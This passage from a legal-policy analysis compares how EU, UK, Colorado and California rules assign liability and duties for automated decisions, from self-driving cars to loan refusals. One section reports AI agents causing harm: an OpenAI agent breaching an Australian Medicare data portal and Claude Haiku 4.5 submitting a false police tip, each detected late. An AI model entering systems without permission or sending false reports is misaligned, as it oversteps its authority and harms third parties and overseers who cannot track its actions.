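Britain has tried to avoid such disputes over self-driving cars by deciding in advance who answers for the driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows vehicles to be authorised if they can drive themselves safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which may be its manufacturer, its software developer or a partnership of the two. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test for self-driving.

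The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, with some exceptions. The protection can continue after the person takes over, if the offence results from what the vehicle did earlier and the person drives to the standard of a careful and competent driver. It does not cover the person's condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge could still commit an offence.

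The immunity applies to criminal law. Victims claim compensation under an earlier act of 2018, which gave insurers the main role, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

The 2024 act is meant to prevent the kind of moral crumple zone Elish described, but it would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe or George McGee in Key Largo. Vasquez was supervising a test car, and McGee was using driver assistance that required his attention, so neither was using an authorised self-driving vehicle. The act's main liability provisions were not in force when it became law. In September 2026 Carrilho reported that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

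Investigators still need records even when someone is named in advance. If the user takes over at 14:05:08 and the car hits a cyclist at 14:05:10, the records need to show exactly when the user took control and what the car was doing before that.

A similar rule for credit could make the bank liable for every automated refusal, including those caused by the bureau's errors, and protect the loan officer from liability. The bank would probably object that it cannot inspect the vendor's model, but it could make access a condition of purchase.

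### Does strict liability make traceability unnecessary?

The directive's recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly. If companies must pay for harm regardless of fault, reconstructing who did what may seem pointless. That view has some merit, because an injured patient needs money for treatment sooner than she needs the history of a model's training data, and a dispute over what each engineer knew could take years.

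But strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. The patient must still show that a defect caused her injury, or establish the facts needed for a presumption, and a British accident victim must show that the car was driving itself.

Companies also need proof to recover money from one another. Under Article 12 of the European Union's directive, a victim can claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage. Article 14 lets that company pursue the others under national law. Suppose the maker of the X-ray software pays the patient €300,000 and blames an image-recognition component that its supplier updated in March. To recover anything, the maker would have to show that the hospital was running the updated version, that the update was defective, and that the old version would have given the scan a higher priority. If the maker kept no record of versions, it would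 bear the whole loss, and the supplier would have little reason to correct the component.

Records may not help the maker recover money from a supplier that was a small company when it put the component on the market, because the directive allows the maker to waive that right by contract. If the maker has done so, the patient would still get her money, but the supplier would pay nothing, even if everyone knew that its update had caused the harm.

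Compensation also does not require anyone to give reasons. Angulo and Neima Benavides, the dead woman's sister, told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had offered "a lot of money" for a confidential settlement. They refused because they wanted the public to know how the company had handled the data. If they had accepted, they would have been compensated, but the jury would never have seen the reconstruction of the crash.

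A legislature could extend strict liability to loans and make the bank refund the applicant's €1,026 without proof of fault. To recover the money from the credit bureau, the bank would need the logged data and model version so that the vendor could rerun the application with the bill marked as settled. If the score rose to 603, the false entry had changed the decision, but if it rose only to 595, the bank would have refused her anyway. A claim for €1,026 would hardly cover the cost of this test. But if the bureau had sent the bank 400 such entries, the bank might have €410,400 to recover, and it could find the other 399 entries only by searching its logs.

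## Which civilian decisions the rules leave out

The invented loan refusal is an easy case for legislators. The applicant is a private person seeking credit, and the software gives her a score, so her case is on nearly every list of protected situations. Small changes to the facts can take it off those lists. Suppose the bank has branches in Lisbon, London, Denver and Sacramento and refuses the same roof loan in each city, after all the relevant rules have started to apply.

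### Five changes to the loan case

| What changes | EU | UK | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The AI Act's high-risk duties and the GDPR apply | Safeguards for automated decisions probably apply, because the officer barely looked | Duties of notice, correction and human review apply | Lending is on the list, but most data on household loans is exempt |
| The applicant is a company | Both fall away | All duties fall away | All duties fall away | All duties fall away |
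| A landlord refuses her a flat | High-risk duties fall away unless the software assesses creditworthiness; the GDPR remains | No change | No change | Housing is on the list, and less of the data is exempt |
| The lender is small | No change | No change | No change | All duties fall away |
| The software only prepares the file | High-risk duties fall away if the software does not profile her | Safeguards fall away | All duties fall away | All duties fall away |
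| An officer studies and signs every refusal | High-risk duties remain; the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may fall away | Safeguards fall away | Duties remain if the score influenced the decision | All duties fall away |

Suppose first that the applicant runs a bakery as a limited company, and the company applies for the €12,000 to repair the bakery's roof. A settled telephone bill could lead the bank to refuse the company, as it did her, but the company could not demand an explanation under any of the four sets of rules. The AI Act's entry on credit covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons, and the other three also protect individuals. If the bank also scored her personally as a guarantor, she would have her rights again for that score. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act does cover business credit, so a refused bakery in Denver would have more protection under that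 older law than under the new state law.

Suppose she next applies to rent a flat. Colorado and California both list housing, and the British rules and the GDPR apply to significant decisions in any field. The AI Act does not list private tenancies, but one of its recitals mentions housing as a reason for strict rules on credit scores. Those rules cover even a decision on a €200 overdraft, and a landlord who buys a credit score would also be using a high-risk system. A landlord whose software predicts which tenants will damage the flat would not.

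The European Commission could probably close this gap without a new law. Article 7 of the current text, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, allows it to add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within an area already listed and pose at least as much risk as the existing entries. One of those areas is access to essential private services. The Commission must consider how much people depend on the outcome, how unequal the parties' power is, and how easily the harm can be reversed. A tenancy refusal would count as serious on all three.

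The size of the lender matters only in California. The state's rules apply to a business that has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, a company below all three thresholds is exempt, while Colorado has no minimum size and includes non-profits. A lender with $20 million in revenue and 15,000 applicants a year could refuse them all by computer in Sacramento and have no obligations to them under these rules.

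California's rules will add little to what many larger lenders owe borrowers in the state. The state privacy law on which the rules depend exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act governs, including most of what a bank collects for a household loan. Colorado's act applies to several kinds of data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

### Preparing the file

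In the fourth variation, the bank stops using the score. Its new software collects the applicant's payslips and the credit bureau's file and puts the main facts on one page, including "telephone bill, €340, unpaid". The officer reads the page and refuses the loan.

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to software that profiles people. A program that copies figures from payslips would qualify, but one that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay would not. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, documents its assessment and registers the system. It must show the assessment to an authority on request but need not show it to the applicant, who also loses the right to an explanation under Article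 86.

Colorado's act similarly excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. This exclusion is reasonable for a program that sorts documents by date, but it works less well for a language model that selects which facts to include. If the model put the unpaid bill in the first line and left out ten years of on-time rent payments, it could influence the officer without producing a score. A regulator would then have to decide whether selecting those facts counted as an inference about her.

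In Lisbon and London, she could still ask the bank for her data and have the false entry corrected, because those rights apply whether or not the decision was automated. In the two American cities, she would have to rely on federal credit law.

### A human signature and other exemptions

In the last variation, the officer checks the evidence, phones the applicant and then signs the refusal. This would probably satisfy the British and Californian tests of human involvement, so the special rules on automated decisions would not apply. The applicant would lose little without those rules, because an officer who made these checks would have discovered that the bill was settled. Their absence matters more for applicants whose officer meets the test only formally.

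A signature is less likely to exempt the bank's decision in Colorado, where the rules apply if an output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that this threshold is far lower than California's, which requires software to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The attorney general's August draft offered two tests. The stricter one for businesses would count almost any effect that was more than "trifling", while the other required the output to be a substantial factor. According to Crenshaw (2026), the October draft chose the second test but presumed influence whenever the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome agreed with it. A company could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

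Crenshaw objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a good tool and a careful reviewer will often agree. That is true, but only the bank knows how its officer reached the decision, so it makes sense for the bank to supply the evidence. The log entry for this refusal shows that the officer confirmed it after 40 seconds without comment, which would not help the bank.

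Other exemptions depend on what the decision is about. Colorado's law and the AI Act's entry on credit both exclude technology for preventing fraud. If the bank's fraud filter had blocked the applicant because of the mismatch over her telephone bill, she could have lost the loan without most of the protection she would have had if rejected for a low score.

Colorado's act covers employment decisions only for work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Uber drivers whom the company treats as contractors would therefore probably have no rights under the act if software deactivated their accounts, while the Dutch authority could fine Uber for this under the GDPR. The act also covers health care, but Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that organisations under the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt from the disclosure duties and the patient's new rights.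 They need only give patients a general notice, though the exemption does not apply to decisions about their own staff.

The law firm Davis Polk concludes that Colorado's new act is narrower in one respect than the 2024 act it replaced and wider in another. The new act has more exemptions, but a decision need only "relate to" access to a listed service to be covered. The old act required the decision to have a material legal or similarly significant effect.

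### Colorado's rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's act applies from 1 January 2027, but it may not be enforceable at first. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the 2024 act before the legislature replaced it. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, xAI claimed that the act compelled speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 24 April 2026, the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. This was the Trump administration's first court action to limit the states' power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

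Three days later, US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) approved a truce to which both sides had agreed. It also covers any replacement act from the same legislative session, and therefore SB 26-189. It has two main terms:

- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement, within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules.
- The attorney general may not investigate or prosecute any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

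The Colorado attorney general's office took comments on its draft rules until 26 October (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). If the filing period began when the final rules were adopted on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file. If the court then rules on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could not act on any violation that occurred before 16 March. A bank could therefore refuse a loan in Denver on 10 January, send no notice and face no state penalty for that refusal. The applicant could not sue under the act either.

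The replacement act has weakened part of xAI's case. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises an argument that liability for unequal results would pressure companies to adjust their systems until the inequalities disappeared. Colorado has since repealed the duty of care at issue in this argument. The compelled-speech claim may survive because the new act still requires companies to send notices, but American courts often accept laws requiring businesses to disclose plain facts.

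Enforcement will be lenient at first even if xAI loses. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible, before taking it to court (Colorado General Assembly). The office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complained that this statement does not bind future decisions. He has a point, since a new attorney general will soon take office. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won the November election.

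### AI agents that harm people without deciding about them

All of these rules cover decisions about people, but an AI agent can cause harm without making such a decision. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

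In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The AI Act's logging requirement would not have covered either agent. It applies to high-risk systems within the Act's territorial scope, and neither agent was scoring borrowers or doing any other listed task in the EU. The Act also exempts research and pre-market testing, except for tests in real-world conditions. Both companies evidently had enough records to work out what had happened, but they could decide what to keep.

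Several laws require incident reports, but they fit these two cases badly. Australian privacy law requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal data it holds. That duty would fall on the government body that runs the portal, which could not report a breach it did not know about. A California law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects and a tip marked as spam probably do not qualify.

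The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If an agent had read patients' records in a Lisbon hospital, the last category might apply. The hospital would also have to report the breach under the GDPR within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the agent's operator stayed silent for three months, the 72 hours would still not begin until the hospital learned of the breach.

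Anthropic seems to have had no specific duty to answer to the affected people. It published its own account on 9 October, so it chose what to disclose and when. The Philadelphia police could criticise the delay, and the Australian government could threaten new laws, but neither had an established right to question the developer and judge its reasons, as a forum in Bovens's sense would.

Suppose the tip had named a real man and detectives had questioned him at work. No organisation had refused him anything, so no law on automated decisions would entitle him to a notice or an explanation. The police had followed a tip, and he was not a customer or user of Anthropic. He might sue the company for negligence or defamation, but first he would have to find out that software had sent the tip.

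The rules could instead apply to an agent's actions, requiring whoever runs it to log what it does on other people's systems. If the agent entered a system or submitted something without permission, the operator would have to tell the system's owner within, say, 72 hours of discovering it. This might have shortened the delay in Australia, if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. It would have helped less in Philadelphia, where part of the delay was in detecting the tip. The rules would also have to require operators to check their logs, at least for agents with access to the open internet.

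### Police, borders and national security

The AI Act's high-risk list includes many uses of AI in policing, migration, asylum and border control, but people have less chance to examine those uses than a bank's use of AI. Providers of high-risk systems for policing and migration register them in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It can also exempt foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police and courts under an international agreement with adequate safeguards.

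Police must notify two national authorities each time they use live facial recognition in public places, but the notification leaves out sensitive operational data. The Commission then publishes annual reports based on combined figures. These could show that police used the technology 300 times in a year, but not why it flagged a particular woman. The Act does forbid police to make a decision with adverse legal effects on her based solely on the match.

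Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive, not the GDPR, and it lets member states restrict people's access to their data to protect an inquiry. British police may skip the usual safeguards for an automated decision if, for example, telling the suspect would obstruct an investigation, but a person must reconsider the decision soon afterwards. In immigration cases, British officials may withhold personal data if disclosing it would be likely to harm immigration control.

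Some secrecy is necessary, because a smuggler who knew how a border system scored lorries could prepare a lorry to pass. But a refused visa applicant with a false entry on file has the same problem as the loan applicant, often with more at stake. One remedy is an independent examiner who can see the file and question officials without revealing everything to the applicant. The Court of Justice chose a similar arrangement for trade secrets when it let a court or data protection authority decide how much CK could see.

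Colorado's list of covered fields includes essential government services and public benefits but does not mention policing. California's rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a state benefits agency that uses a scoring system.

### The Council of Europe convention

A treaty could set a minimum standard across these systems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention covers activities throughout an AI system's life that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without listing sectors.

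Countries that ratify it must ensure accountability for harmful effects on those interests. Where a system may significantly affect human rights, they must also ensure that relevant information is recorded and that affected people get enough of it to contest decisions. These requirements come closer to a general duty of answerability than any of the four sets of rules in the table.

The convention requires each country to apply its obligations to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other private actors, such as the bank, a country may either apply those obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The obligations don't cover national security, defence or most research. Because the convention binds states, the loan applicant could not use it directly to demand an answer from the bank.

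The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it. A year after it opened for signature, it still lacked those ratifications, and it is unconfirmed whether it has taken effect since.

No civilian counterpart to the UN weapons talks is under way. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN created in 2025, covers non-military AI, but it is a forum for discussion with no mandate to draft a treaty.

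### The argument over a general duty

Legislators could make organisations answerable for every automated decision with serious consequences, instead of adding more entries to the lists. Anyone whose access to money, work, housing or care depended partly on software could ask for the main reasons, correct false data and have someone reconsider the result.

One argument for covering more decisions is that the present lists are hard to justify. Legislators had reasons to start with credit and employment, where scoring is common, but a decision does the same harm whether or not a statute lists it. A refused tenant needs somewhere to live in Lisbon as much as in Denver, even if the two cities' laws cover different decisions.

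The other argument is that organisations can avoid narrow rules by changing their systems or procedures. A vendor can replace its score with a summary, a bank can add a signature, and a New York employer can give its hiring software slightly less weight. In October the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, called Colorado's draft rules a positive step, but its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

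The US Chamber of Commerce sees the opposite danger. In September, Crenshaw (2026) warned in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that broad definitions would cover ordinary business activity, and that small firms might abandon AI tools or leave the state because they could not absorb the costs. The draft also required a human reviewer who did not work under the original decision-maker, which a landlord with one employee could hardly provide.

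The cost of a general duty depends on what it requires. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 applicants a year, 5% of them ask why, and each answer takes half an hour. The bank would spend 100 hours a year answering, or two and a half working weeks for one employee. The cost would be much higher if the bank had to pay the vendor to rerun an opaque model each time, or if every applicant could demand a full review by an independent person. A general duty could therefore require every organisation to give reasons and correct errors, but require independent review only from larger ones.

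Crenshaw also objects that the draft would in effect ban any system whose individual results nobody can explain. This could be a real loss for medical imaging, but probably only a small one for household loans, where readable models may do about as well.

Overlap with existing law is a stronger objection in some fields than in others. The Chamber wants notices under federal credit law to satisfy Colorado's act automatically. Banking and technology groups also complained at the October hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Sending an applicant two letters about the same refusal would help nobody. But exempting any company that another law regulates would recreate the gaps, because a law can govern a hospital's use of patient data without entitling patients to reasons. A better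 exemption would apply only where the other law gives people an equivalent answer.

Critics of the AI Act add that lawmakers cannot keep up with the technology or with their own timetables. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the July amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time. Events support some of this criticism, since the EU postponed its deadline with three weeks to go and Colorado repealed its first act before it took effect.

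Her criticism is more persuasive against detailed technical duties than against a duty to give reasons. Conformity assessments and logging standards have to change as systems change. American lenders had to give reasons when they used paper scorecards, and they still have to when they use machine learning, because the duty concerns what the lender must tell the applicant.

A general duty would still need a threshold, and courts would have to decide which decisions count as consequential. The GDPR shows that they can. Its test of significance applies in any sector and to organisations of any size, and CK could rely on it in a dispute over a phone contract. The GDPR's main gap is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

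France closed that gap for public bodies in its Digital Republic Act of 2016. When an authority bases an individual decision even partly on an algorithm, it must tell the person. On request, it must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and how it weighted them, subject to exceptions for matters such as public security. A legislature could extend this model to banks and landlords. The extended model would still not help a man whom an AI agent had falsely reported to the police, unless the duty also covered what software does to people when no decision is being made about them.
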